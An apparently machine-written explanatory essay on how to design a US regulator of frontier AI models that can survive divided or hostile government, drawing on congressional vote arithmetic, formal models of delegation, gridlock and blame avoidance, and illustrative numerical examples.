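# Designing an AI regulator for divided or hostile government

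## What an AI regulator depends on, and how politicians control it

An AI oversight authority is a public body that can test, set rules for, or restrict the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and the companies that develop them. US bills usually define frontier models by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Like every regulator, an AI oversight authority gets its legal powers, budget and leaders from elected politicians, so it has to work under politicians who disagree about its mission, and sometimes under politicians who oppose it.

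As of December 2026, no US federal statute creates a regulator for frontier AI. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* puts them at 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and 260 of 435 in the House, with two Louisiana runoffs due on 12 December. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and President Donald Trump, a Republican, can veto its bills until his term ends in January 2029.

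The law firm Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Its *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes many bills and frameworks on frontier models, some of them bipartisan, but all are still proposals, and the firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Meanwhile, the federal government has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

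### Divided government and three kinds of hostility

Under divided government, one party holds the presidency and another holds at least one chamber of the legislature. A hostile executive is a president or government that opposes the authority's mission or uses the authority's powers for other purposes. Either condition can exist without the other. A president whose party also controls Congress can be hostile, and members of Congress may then have little reason to object. Whether the present administration would be hostile depends on the authority that Congress proposes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the administration to keep to a "light-touch" policy, which leaves room for some oversight.

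Neglect is the easiest way for a hostile president to weaken an AI authority. The president leaves the top post empty, asks Congress for little money and lets draft rules sit. None of this takes a vote, and it produces few decisions that anyone could challenge. Repeal is more visible, because the president or Congress has to revoke the legal act the authority rests on. A president can also keep the authority running and turn its powers on chosen targets, such as a disfavored company, while sparing friends. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the secretary of commerce suspend a developer's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", and a secretary acting in bad faith would need only a plausible technical finding to do so.

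Two vetoes from Trump's second term show how hard it can be to establish a motive. Trump said he vetoed a drinking-water project in Colorado because of its cost, but KSL's *Republican-led House fails to override Trump vetoes* reports that Colorado Democrats saw the veto as punishment for the state's imprisonment of Tina Peters, a former election official. When Trump vetoed a bill for the Miccosukee Tribe in Florida, his own explanation cited the tribe's opposition to his immigration policy.

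Defenses against one kind of hostility can make another kind more dangerous. Guaranteed funding and broad emergency powers would help a regulator survive neglect, but they would also make it more useful to a president who wants to punish a company.

### The votes a law needs from January 2027

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority blocks a bill by refusing to end debate. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, counts the Democrats four short. Budget reconciliation bills, which deal with taxes and spending, can pass with 51 votes, but their content is strictly limited. Such a bill could plausibly fund an AI authority but probably not give it the power to halt a model.

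If the president vetoes a bill, Congress can still enact it if two thirds of the members voting in each chamber support it. With every seat filled and every member voting, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators. Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Since 1789, Congress has overridden 112 of 1,531 regular vetoes, or about 7%. Those figures exclude pocket vetoes, which Congress cannot override. Outlook India's *Trump’s ‘Mr Veto’ Strategy* (2026) counts 12 Trump vetoes over two terms and one override, on the annual defense bill in his first term.

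Support for a bill doesn't reliably predict support for overriding its veto. Congress had passed both the Colorado and Miccosukee bills unanimously, yet the House failed to override either veto in January 2026. Fox News' *Dozens of House Republicans defy Trump, join Democrats* (2026) reports that 35 Republicans joined 213 Democrats on the Colorado bill, and 24 joined 212 Democrats on the Miccosukee bill. In the new House, if every Democrat voted to override, 35 Republican defections would be enough but 24 would not. An override would still need the votes of a quarter of the Senate's 44 Republicans.

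The filibuster therefore matters mainly for bills that Trump is willing to sign, where four Republican senators would be enough. For bills he opposes, 60 votes would not override his veto. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) also concludes that, because of the veto, even the most sweeping change to the rule could have no effect until 2029. Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* that Democrats are also divided over whether to change it.

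The remaining option is to bargain over bills that both sides need to pass. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) points to the 12 annual appropriations bills, which fund the government. Trump told an interviewer that he would become "Mr. Veto" and that "at some point we'll probably make deals". Such a deal could create an AI authority, but its design would have to suit the president, and later presidents may use the authority too.

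The same thresholds protect a statute once it exists. A later president who wants to repeal it needs a House majority and, under current rules, 60 senators, but can neglect it without any vote in Congress.

### The levers and who holds them

Politicians control an agency through at least eight levers. The most basic is the founding instrument, the statute or executive order that creates the agency. A president can revoke a predecessor's order as quickly as it was signed. Of the 220 executive orders Trump signed in his first term, 72 were no longer in force by January 2025, many because Joe Biden had revoked them. The federal testing center, which began as the AI Safety Institute, has had three names under two presidents. An order can also do less than a statute, because a president can use it to direct officials but generally needs statutory authority to impose new duties on private companies.

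The founding instrument also determines where in government the authority sits. SCSP's *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, an early draft from a US think tank, compares a standalone agency, an office in an existing department and a unit in the White House. A standalone agency would gather expertise in one place but would be slow and costly to set up. An office in a department could use the department's existing powers and staff but would inherit its priorities. A White House unit could not regulate directly and would depend on other agencies to act. The draft's pros and cons do not cover a change of president. This is a serious gap, because a new president could close a White House unit more easily than either of the others.

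The president nominates the head of an agency, and the Senate confirms most nominees by simple majority. From January, a nominee will need six Democratic votes if all 44 Republicans vote in favor and the vice president breaks the tie. The Senate can reject a bad candidate but cannot make the president nominate a good one, and an acting official can run the agency while the post is vacant.

Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the president can dismiss most agency heads without cause. This power has an effect even when unused, because an official who expects to be dismissed over a decision may drop it before the White House objects. It also weakens other safeguards, such as having several commissioners share each decision. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, has five seats by law for this reason, but it voted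 2 to 0 in July 2026 to seek comment on a statement that federal law can displace some state AI laws.

Congress and the president share control of the budget. They have to agree on each year's appropriations unless Congress overrides a veto, which it has done for 12 of 83 vetoed appropriations bills, about twice its usual rate. But an appropriation does not guarantee that a regulator receives the money. KSL notes that Trump canceled billions of dollars in spending during the first year of his second term. Even if Congress funded an AI testing program, the executive could decline to hire the testers.

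The authority controls its own rulemaking, and politicians influence it through the authority's head. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons for the final version, which makes rules slow to write and slow to undo. Congress can overturn a regulation faster, by simple majority, but the president still has to sign the resolution, as Hindustan Times' *Trump says he will be ‘Mr Veto’* explains. This shortcut therefore works best when one party holds both the presidency and Congress and wants to undo its predecessors' rules, and it will be of little use to Democrats in 2027.

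White House review gives the president a second way to control agencies' rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reads draft rules and can send them back. Lawyers have long disputed whether a president can impose this review on agencies whose heads have removal protection, meaning that the president may dismiss them only for causes such as neglect of duty. *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (Datla and Revesz, 2013) argues that a president can, unless Congress exempts the agency by statute. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* (Jamison, 2026) argues that review can make policy more consistent across government but also ties rules more closely to the current president's wishes.

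Legislative oversight is the strongest power Congress can use alone. A House or Senate committee can demand documents, issue subpoenas and question officials in public, and the president cannot veto any of this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to investigate AI companies, chips and ties between the White House and industry. It also reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. An AI authority could therefore have to answer to several committees with different demands. Members of Congress can also use oversight to control an agency. Jamison quotes members telling agency leaders, "You belong to us. Remember that and you'll be alright."

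Courts get involved only when someone sues. A judge can block a rule within days, but a final decision can take years, and politicians may change the rule before then. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's AI law. Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

The table gives rough spans for what each lever can do. They vary with the agency and the wording of its statute.

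| Lever | Who holds it | Within a month | Within a year | Over a presidential term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | President for an order; Congress and president for a statute | Revocation of an order; no change to a statute | A new body under a new order; amendments to a statute through a must-pass bill | Full repeal of a statute, if its opponents win enough seats |
| Appointment | President and Senate | An acting head | A long vacancy or a rejected nominee | The president's choices in all senior posts |
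| Removal | President | A dismissed head | A reorganization and departures of senior staff | Staff who avoid decisions the White House may dislike |
| Budget | Congress and president; the executive spends the money | A freeze on hiring and contracts | Canceled testing programs | A loss of specialists that takes years to repair |
| Rulemaking | The authority's head, within the statute | A halt to unfinished rules | Proposals to replace existing rules | New rules in force, with lawsuits under way or finished |
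| White House review | President | A hold on a draft rule | A rewrite or a long delay | Rules that follow the president's priorities |
| Legislative oversight | Each chamber of Congress | Requests for documents and subpoenas | Hearings and published findings | A public record that later Congresses and voters can use |
| Courts | Judges, after a lawsuit | A temporary block | A first ruling | Appeals and a precedent that binds later presidents |

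The president holds most of the powers that can affect the authority within a month. Congress can issue subpoenas quickly, but it must pass a bill to change the authority's powers or funding. A hostile president can therefore do a lot of damage before Congress finishes its first hearings.

### Independence, accountability and political durability

Independence is the extent to which an authority can make decisions without day-to-day direction from politicians. Datla and Revesz surveyed the statutes of US agencies for seven features: removal protection, fixed terms, a multi-member board, partisan balance, the power to conduct its own lawsuits, the power to send budgets and comments directly to Congress, and the power to decide cases. No feature appeared in every agency commonly called independent, and many ordinary executive agencies had some of them. Datla and Revesz conclude that courts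 should not infer a protection that Congress left out. It therefore makes sense for anyone drafting an AI statute to write down each protection separately.

Making a regulator more independent does not always make it better. Reformers created the early US commissions to bring expertise into government, but by the 1960s critics had found that these agencies, too, made poor decisions and fell under the influence of the industries they regulated. Jamison favors independence because companies invest less when politicians can change the rules after the money is spent. Where independence weakens, Jamison suggests clearer statutes, stricter procedures and rules that nobody can change for a set period. Those remedies may suit telephone networks better than frontier AI, where a rule fixed for five years could outlast several generations of models.

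Accountability means that an authority has to explain its decisions, including decisions not to act, to someone who can impose consequences. Political durability is how well an authority keeps its powers, staff and purpose after the coalition that created it loses office. An agency can keep its building and budget through a change of government and still not be politically durable, if new leaders change its purpose.

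These qualities can conflict. Suppose Congress funds an AI authority through fees from developers instead of annual appropriations. A hostile majority in Congress can no longer cut off its funding, so the authority becomes more independent of Congress and probably more durable. But it also becomes less accountable. If it later stops testing new models, the committees that oversee it can hold hearings but can no longer threaten its funding. If the president can also dismiss its head at will, the authority answers mainly to the White House.

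## Formal models of why divided legislatures insulate agencies

When Congress makes a regulator more independent, it gives up some of its power to correct the regulator's mistakes. Since the 1980s, political scientists have used formal models to work out when that is worth doing. They specify who the players are, what each wants and who moves first, and then deduce what each would do. Gersen's (2011) survey of this literature, *Designing Agencies*, identifies two premises behind most of it: agencies often want different things from legislators, and they know more about their subject than legislators do.

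Gersen gives examples of agencies denying their own authority, contrary to many scholars' assumption that agencies try to expand their powers. The Environmental Protection Agency insisted in a 2007 Supreme Court case that it had no authority over greenhouse gases, and for many years the Food and Drug Administration took the same position on tobacco. An AI oversight authority under a neglectful president would probably also claim too little authority.

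### Control through procedures

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, explain why a new law often fails to restore the original policy after an agency departs from what Congress wanted. In their model, the favorite policies of the House, the Senate and the president form a triangle on a map of possible policies. A new law needs the consent of all three, because the model leaves out veto overrides. If the agency moves policy from the original compromise to another point inside the triangle, at least one of the three prefers the new policy and will block a return. If the agency moves policy outside the triangle, all three want a change, but they now bargain from a different starting point and are unlikely to arrive at the old compromise.

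McCubbins and colleagues' main example is air pollution. Courts read the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 as requiring the EPA to prevent significant deterioration of air quality. McCubbins and colleagues argue that Congress had not anticipated this reading and could not agree to undo it. Congress instead changed the EPA's procedures in 1977, requiring a fuller written record and clearer reasons for each rule.

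Control therefore has to be in place before the agency acts. In a 1987 article, the same three scholars had proposed that procedures can keep an agency close to the enacting coalition's wishes even if nobody in Congress is watching. Some procedures determine whose information counts. A drug company has to prove that its product is safe before selling it, but in the 1989 article's chemical example, the regulator had to prove danger. For frontier models, an AI authority with no staff would hold up every new model under the drug rule and let every model through under the chemical rule.

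Other procedures work by slowing the agency down. An agency that has to publish its proposals before adopting them cannot surprise politicians with a finished policy. But delay does not prevent a hostile agency head from leaving the rules in place and ending their enforcement.

McCubbins and colleagues expect legislators to give the groups that fought over the original law a continuing role in the agency's decisions, and to favor the winning side. They call this stacking the deck. It doesn't always work. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, a study of Medicare payment reform, found the agency more responsive to doctors who expected lower fees than to the doctors the reform was meant to help.

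The president has an advantage throughout, because presidents can dismiss agency heads and issue executive orders without the consent of either chamber. McCubbins and colleagues infer from this that Congress will care more about agency structure than the president does. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president's advantage extends to most of the agencies Congress had tried to shield from it.

### A worked example of gridlock

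A simpler version puts policy on a single scale, from 0 for no federal oversight of frontier models to 10 for the strictest oversight anyone proposes. The president prefers 2. The median legislator, who has as many stricter colleagues as laxer ones, prefers 6.

The 100 senators can be ordered from laxest to strictest. Supporters of a stricter law need 60 votes to end a filibuster, so they need the 41st-laxest senator, who is at 5. Supporters of a laxer law need the 41st-strictest senator, who is at 7. If the president vetoes a stricter law, its supporters need 67 votes to override, so they need the 34th-laxest senator, who is at 4. Political scientists call these three senators pivots. The positions are illustrative, and the example leaves out the House. In the Senate that meets in January, both pivots on the lax side would be Republicans if every Republican were laxer than every Democrat.

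The model assumes that everyone prefers the policy closest to their own point and that the median legislator proposes the bills. If existing policy is between 4 and 6, the median legislator wants something stricter. The president vetoes the stricter bill, and the senator at 4 won't vote to override because the bill would move policy further from 4. If existing policy is between 6 and 7, the median legislator wants something laxer and the president would sign it, but the senator at 7 filibusters. So no bill can change a policy anywhere from 4 to 7. This range is called the gridlock interval, which Krehbiel developed in *Pivotal Politics* (1998).

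| Existing policy | Policy after the median legislator's best bill | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | The senator at 4 prefers 6 to 0 and votes to override |
| 3 | 5 | The senator at 4 accepts nothing stricter than 5 |
| 4 | 4 | The senator at 4 votes against any override |
| 6 | 6 | The median legislator wants no change |
| 7 | 7 | The senator at 7 filibusters |
| 9 | 6 | The president signs, and the senator at 7 prefers 6 to 9 |

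The senator at 5 matters only when the president is willing to sign a stricter bill. If the president were at 6, the interval would shrink to between 5 and 7.

Suppose Congress, starting from no oversight, has enacted a law at 6, and the president controls the agency that carries it out. The wording of the law stays the same, but the agency tests fewer models and accepts weaker safety plans until policy in practice has fallen to 4. The median legislator wants to restore 6 but cannot, because the president would veto the bill and the senator at 4 would sustain the veto.

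The president would prefer to go to 2, but the senator at 4 would then accept a bill as strict as 6. From 3, the senator would accept a bill as strict as 5, so the president does best by stopping at 4. In practice, a president could still go lower until Congress managed to pass a bill.

An insulated agency could hold policy at 6, where Congress put it, if its leaders share the median legislator's view and the president cannot dismiss them. No bill could then move it. But nothing in the model makes the leaders prefer 6. If they prefer 7, they can move policy there, and the senator at 7 will block any bill to reverse the move. Insulation removes the president's influence but leaves the agency free to choose any policy between 4 and 7.

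It also makes mistakes harder to fix. Suppose that after two years the tests prove expensive and catch few dangerous models, and the median legislator now prefers 5. The senator at 7 is unconvinced and filibusters. The president would lower policy to 5 but does not control the agency. A policy that most legislators consider mistaken therefore stays in force unless the agency's leaders change their minds. A president who controlled the agency would make the same correction in weeks.

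### Bureaucratic and coalitional drift

Bureaucratic drift is an agency's departure from what the enacting coalition wanted, and coalitional drift is later politicians' departure from what that coalition wanted. Horn and Shepsle (1989), in a commentary on the article by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, pointed out that protecting against bureaucratic drift tends to increase coalitional drift. If Congress makes an agency respond quickly to its committees, the agency will respond just as quickly when other people sit on those committees. Making the agency hard for later politicians to influence also reduces the influence of today's politicians.

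The best compromise depends on how soon the coalition expects to lose power. Democrats in January 2027 are in an unusual position because the hostile president is already in office. Delegating to an agency that the president controls would expose the law to drift from its first day. Waiting for a friendlier president would not solve the problem, since a hostile one could take over the same agency four years later.

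Moe (1989) argues in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* that an agency's opponents help design it. In the American system, a bill's opponents usually have enough votes to demand concessions. When they cannot stop the agency, they use those votes to weaken it by demanding divided authority, cumbersome procedures and openings for outside interference. Supporters also have reason to accept rigid rules, because they fear what future politicians would do with a flexible agency. Both sides may therefore vote for a structure that nobody would choose if the goal were good regulation. One of Moe's cases is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which at first had to invite outside groups to draft safety standards before it could write its own.

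The worked example leads to a similar conclusion. The senator at 4 has the deciding vote on an override and gets their ideal outcome from an agency that the president can pull down to 4. That senator would accept an insulated agency at 6 over no oversight at all, but given any chance to bargain would ask for the same law without the insulation. Anyone who needs Republican votes for an AI authority will probably face this request, and it may look like a good-government measure. A quorum rule, for instance, stops two or three commissioners from acting for an absent majority, but it also lets a president shut down the agency by leaving seats empty.

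Moe's argument is more persuasive about how weak agencies come about than about how to recognize one in a draft bill, because the same clause can strengthen or weaken an agency. For example, a duty to consult five departments might improve a testing standard or stall it, depending on whether the departments have a deadline.

### How much power to delegate

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, treat delegation as a choice between two imperfect ways of making policy. Congress can write the details itself and be wrong about the facts, or leave them to an agency that knows more but has its own aims. A stripped-down version shows the trade-off. Let m be the median legislator's favorite outcome and a the outcome the agency will produce, and suppose that each legislator's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and their own favorite. If Congress writes a fixed rule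 aimed at m, unforeseen events push the outcome away from m, and the average loss equals σ², the variance of those events. If Congress delegates to an agency that can see the events and adjust, the loss is (m − a)². Delegation pays when

(m − a)² < σ².

If the median legislator is at 6 and the president can pull the agency to 4, the loss from delegation is 4. Congress should then write the rule itself unless σ, the typical size of a surprise, is more than 2 points. If insulation keeps the agency at 5, the loss is 1, and Congress does better by delegating whenever σ is more than 1 point. Epstein and O'Halloran therefore predict that Congress delegates less under divided government and that, when it does delegate, it favors bodies further from the president.

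Volden (2002) adds the president's veto to a model of this kind, which complicates the prediction. A president can veto a detailed bill and hold out for one that leaves more to the agencies the White House controls. Congress may then have to grant more discretion than it would like to get any law at all. This is a real possibility for a bill that Trump would have to sign.

Flexibility has an advantage that does not depend on expertise. In *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, Callander and Krehbiel (2012) model two periods of lawmaking. Between them, the effects of existing policy shift by a fixed amount, with equal odds of either direction. Everyone can see the shift, but Congress often cannot respond because a law needs the consent of pivotal legislators on both sides. In the model, legislators who cannot agree on a new policy may still agree to let an agency adjust the old one.

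On the scale from 0 to 10, a fixed law at 6 whose effects shift by 1 point ends up at 5 or 7, both of which lie in the gridlock interval. With squared losses, the senator at 7 expects an average loss of 2 from the fixed law and a loss of 1 from an agency that keeps the outcome at 6. The same is true of the senator at 5. The president expects a loss of 17 from the fixed law and 16 from the agency. The agency lowers every player's expected loss by 1 because they all dislike uncertainty and the agency removes it.

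Callander and Krehbiel find that real legislatures would usually fall short of this ideal, since whoever controls the agenda can exploit the shift for their own side. A more serious problem for an AI authority is that the agency in their model has the same preferences in both periods. If a president replaces the agency's head between periods and moves the outcome to 4, the median legislator loses 4, compared with an average of 1 under the fixed law, and the senator at 7 loses 9 instead of 2. Unless the agency is insulated from such changes, legislators on the strict side would prefer a rigid law to a flexible agency, even though they know the law will become outdated.

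*Delegation and Positive-Sum Bureaucracies* presents a model in which presidential review of an agency's rules can benefit Congress as well as the president, most likely when the two want similar policies and the agency wants different ones. From January 2027 the president and Congress will probably disagree on policy, so Congress would lose little by exempting the authority from White House review. Under a later president who agrees with Congress, the exemption could deprive Congress of useful review.

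### Police patrols and fire alarms

All these designs rely on somebody noticing when an agency departs from its purpose. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to find out. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems itself, for example by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture). In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up a system for citizens and interest groups to watch the agency and complain when something is wrong. This requires much less effort from legislators and directs their attention to problems that voters care about.

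Fire-alarm oversight, in which Congress relies on complaints, suits an agency whose failures hurt people who know they have been hurt. A company that cannot release its model because the authority is slow will call its senators immediately. If the authority stops testing models for dangerous capabilities, the public is at risk but has no way of knowing, because only the authority and a few companies have the evidence. Congress would therefore hear far more about excessive strictness than about neglect, and a committee could conclude that the authority was too strict when it was barely doing its job.

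Legislators can fix part of this by helping more people find and report problems, through published test results, protection for whistleblowers and access for outside researchers. Regular inspections would still be necessary, but they are expensive, and each committee has a reason to leave them to another. Congress could assign them to the Government Accountability Office, which can employ technical staff and answers to Congress.

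An alarm also does little if nobody can respond to it. McCubbins and colleagues note that oversight deters an agency only if politicians can credibly threaten to reverse its decisions or punish it. When the president has pulled policy down to 4, a committee can prove this publicly and still lack the votes to change the policy.

### Peterson's model of political turnover

A hostile successor can learn how to use an agency from the same procedures that constrain it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) develops this idea for AI that governments use in work such as reviewing cases and drafting official decisions. It does not model the regulation of AI companies.

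The model has three stages. First, a legislature or long-term investment establishes safeguards, such as access controls and fast appeals. Next, institutions under pressure to modernize decide how much of their work to route through AI and how far to standardize its review. Finally, a new executive takes over and is either democratic or bent on weakening legal constraints. An executive bent on weakening them can break the rules openly or look for harmful actions that pass review. Because review gives stable answers, officials can submit a proposal, revise it if it fails and try again.

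In Peterson's main version, the probability that this search succeeds is

p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + ηxs)).

Here x is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, and s is the degree of standardization, from 0 to 1. μ₀ is the risk that exists without any such system, and η measures how easily insiders can turn feedback into usable actions. Better safeguards lower both μ₀ and η. The threshold result gives the largest x that keeps p within a chosen limit. With a limit of 50%, μ₀ at 0.1 and η at 2, a system with s = 0.5 reaches the limit when it handles about 59% of decisions, and one with s = 0.8 reaches it at about 37%. These inputs are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones.

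Peterson's equation has no tipping point, although Peterson describes the danger as rising sharply past a threshold. The analyst chooses that threshold. If standardization stays constant, each increase in scale adds slightly less risk than the one before. Risk can accelerate if standardization grows with scale, as Peterson expects it to because human reviewers cannot keep up with a large system.

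The codification dilemma is the more useful result. Standardized procedures make open lawbreaking easier to detect, but this benefit shrinks as the worst abuses disappear, while the review process keeps getting easier to learn. Beyond some point, further standardization can increase the total risk. Peterson separates records that let outsiders check a decision, which reduce risk, from uniform approval criteria that insiders can practice on, which increase it. Reformers often introduce the two together. The reversal may not occur if clearer rules also shrink the gray area in which lawful and unlawful actions are hard to tell apart. Peterson covers this exception in an appendix. It is substantial because legislatures often write detailed rules to shrink that gray area.

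Only part of this applies to a regulator of AI companies. It would deal with a handful of developers and make relatively few major decisions, so a hostile head would have little chance to learn by trial and error. Each decision would also affect a wealthy company with good lawyers, who would challenge it quickly. Peterson's model concerns harmful actions that pass review, so it offers little guidance on a neglectful head who takes no action.

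The model applies better to targeted abuse, such as a secretary of commerce using the FRONTIER Act against a disfavored company. If the evaluators worked for the secretary, officials could ask for new tests and redraft the technical finding until it satisfied the department's lawyers. Peterson's remedies make sense here. They would limit how many versions officials can submit, separate the people who evaluate from the people who act, and allow bad decisions to be reversed quickly. A statute could require the authority to disclose every test it ran on a model, including those that found no danger. If the authority used AI to review developers' safety reports in bulk, Peterson's argument would apply almost directly.

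### Assumptions that fail for AI

The gridlock interval rests on the assumption that all disagreement fits on one scale. Frontier AI policy involves several questions, including which models to test, whether federal law should displace state law (preemption) and how to treat smaller developers. Legislators can trade across these questions. A senator who wants light federal testing might accept strict testing in exchange for preemption, so a policy that looks stuck on one scale may be movable. Having several questions also gives a hostile agency head more options. In another of their examples, McCubbins and colleagues show how an agency can split the coalition that created it by changing a second feature of the policy, such as how much it favors established firms over new ones. An AI authority could similarly keep its tests strict but waive them for the president's allies.

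The models also assume that everyone knows what everyone else wants. Few members of Congress have a long voting record on frontier AI, and a serious incident could move the pivots within days. Recorded votes can also mislead. In the worked example, a senator who prefers a bill to existing policy votes for it and then votes to override its veto, but some House Republicans supported the Colorado and Miccosukee bills and then voted to sustain Trump's vetoes. When a president treats an override as a test of loyalty, the gridlock interval is wider than it would be if members voted only on policy.

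The assumption of slow change matters most for AI. Callander and Krehbiel allow for one shift, equally likely to go either way, but frontier models' capabilities change several times a year, mostly in one direction. A law that covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations becomes laxer, without anyone amending it, as developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computation. Suppose this lowers effective strictness by half a point a year. A law at 6 would reach 4 after four years, a single presidential term, and Congress could not raise it in that time. Six months later it would be at 3.75. Congress could then act, but the senator at 4 would accept nothing stricter than 4.25.

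## Models of blame for acting and for waiting

Politicians care about who takes the blame for a policy, which can lead them to leave a dangerous policy in place even when they have the votes to change it. The gridlock models leave this out because, in them, politicians care only about which policy results.

### Avoiding blame and passing it on

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. Weaver traces this to voters' negativity bias, the tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. If a law delays every new frontier model by three months and prevents one serious accident, companies and their customers notice the delay, but nobody can identify the accident that didn't happen, so a legislator who votes for the law gets complaints and little thanks.

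Weaver expects legislators who want to avoid blame to use strategies such as keeping the subject off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the decision to someone else, and joining the popular side once it is clear which side that is. After a serious AI accident, the visible loss would be the accident, and legislators who had blocked a law would have to explain why they did so. Many would probably switch sides. Blame avoidance could therefore produce years of delay followed by a hurried law.

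Legislators can hand a decision to someone else by creating an agency. Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative choice of regulatory forms*, asks why Congress sets up agencies when it could write laws for courts to enforce. Scholars often answer that modern problems are complex and legislators are busy. Fiorina calls these answers "largely rationalizations", because politicians find the time when they have a reason to. An earlier version of the article lists avoiding the political harm of regulating directly as one possible motive. A member of Congress could take credit for creating an AI authority and later criticize it for delaying a popular model. Fiorina draws no firm conclusion about how much this motive matters.

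Under divided government, Epstein and O'Halloran's model of delegation and blame-shifting imply opposite choices. If Democrats care only about policy, they should give little discretion to an agency that President Trump controls. If they care mostly about blame, they should give it a lot, because the president would then be to blame for any failure to use it. A broad grant of power to a hostile executive may be good politics for the party that writes it and still leave frontier models untested.

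Scapegoating can also damage the agency. *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and the Battle for Credit* models a politician who can publicly blame or credit an official who cares about their own reputation. That choice may affect how willing the official is to work in future. An AI authority that is blamed for every accident and gets no credit for years without one may struggle to keep its best evaluators.

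Shifting responsibility for a decision can be useful. Brookings' *Policy leadership and the blame trap* suggests that a temporary commission of unelected members could reach a deal in private, where nobody has to defend a party position. This might help Congress agree on a statute, but someone would still have to take the blame for each later decision about an AI model.

### Bargaining in front of voters

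*The politics of blame* (Groseclose and McCarty, 2001) models a Congress and a president who know each other's preferences but bargain in front of voters who are unsure what the president wants. The president wants to look moderate, and Congress wants the president to look extreme.

Consider an example on the scale from 0 to 10, leaving out filibusters and veto overrides. Policy is at 0, meaning no federal oversight. Congress prefers 6, and voters don't know whether the president prefers 2 or 4. A president at 4 would sign a bill at 6, because 6 is closer to 4 than 0 is. A president at 2 would veto it but would sign a bill at 3. Suppose the president is at 2 and Congress knows this. Congress sends the bill at 6 anyway, and the veto shows voters that the president is at 2. Policy stays at 0, although both sides would have preferred 3. Concern about voters can also help a bill pass, if a president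 signs a stricter bill than they would like in order to avoid looking extreme.

*New Directions in Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and Gibson, 2020) gives family leave as a real example. A Democratic Congress sent President George H. W. Bush a family leave bill shortly before the 1992 election, knowing that he would veto it and that an override would fail. Democrats campaigned on the issue, won the presidency and enacted family leave in 1993.

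Scholars disagree about how common such vetoes are. In an earlier study, Cameron found few in the twentieth century, but he counted only prominent vetoes that came shortly before a presidential election and led to a hopeless override attempt. Gilmour's *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes* uses news reports to check what observers expected when Congress passed each vetoed bill. Across six Congresses under divided government between 1987 and 2000, reporters considered 30 vetoes certain, the president had threatened another 17, and only 13 were in doubt. Gilmour also checked 86 important or controversial bills that became law. Reporters had called a veto certain for none, and only one had faced a veto threat at final passage, so the forecasts were reliable.

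Gilmour's evidence shows that Congress often passes bills it knows the president will veto, but it is weaker on why. Legislators may want to embarrass the president, or they may believe in the bill and want to build support for a later attempt. The family leave bill served both purposes. Cameron and Gibson add another motive, convincing a party's own activists and donors that its politicians are committed. Those supporters may favor a bill because it is too strict to pass.

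Democrats could try the same tactic on Trump from January 2027. But Republican senators would probably filibuster a bill written mainly to provoke a veto, and they would take the blame instead of the president. If four Republicans did support the bill, voters would find it harder to dismiss as a partisan trap.

### Two errors and the default rule

An AI authority can err by allowing a harmful new model or by holding back a safe one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make the same errors with new drugs, and its officials tend to delay because the penalties are unequal. According to *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, approving a harmful drug can bring congressional investigations and end careers, while delaying a useful one is "usually a nonevent".

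Carpenter's (2007) *Reputation and Power* argues that caution also protects the agency's influence, because the FDA owes much of its power to its reputation for protecting patients and for scientific accuracy. Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) quotes Carpenter on the most vivid event behind that reputation, when FDA officer Frances Kelsey refused to let the drug thalidomide onto the US market. Thousands of children were born with severe birth defects in Europe and Australia, where companies sold the drug.

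An AI authority would find it harder to earn such a reputation. Other countries' experience with thalidomide proved Kelsey right, but if the authority blocks a frontier model, the developer will probably not release it elsewhere, so the public may never learn whether it was dangerous.

An example with invented numbers shows how blame can distort the authority's choice. Suppose releasing a harmful model causes society a loss of 1,000, and needlessly delaying a safe one causes a loss of 10. If a model has a 2% chance of causing harm, the expected loss is 20 from releasing it and 9.8 from holding it back, since the delay has a 98% chance of being needless. Delay is therefore the right choice. If the chance of harm is 0.1%, the expected loss is 1 from release and 9.99 from delay, so release is right. The expected losses are equal when the chance of harm is about 1%.

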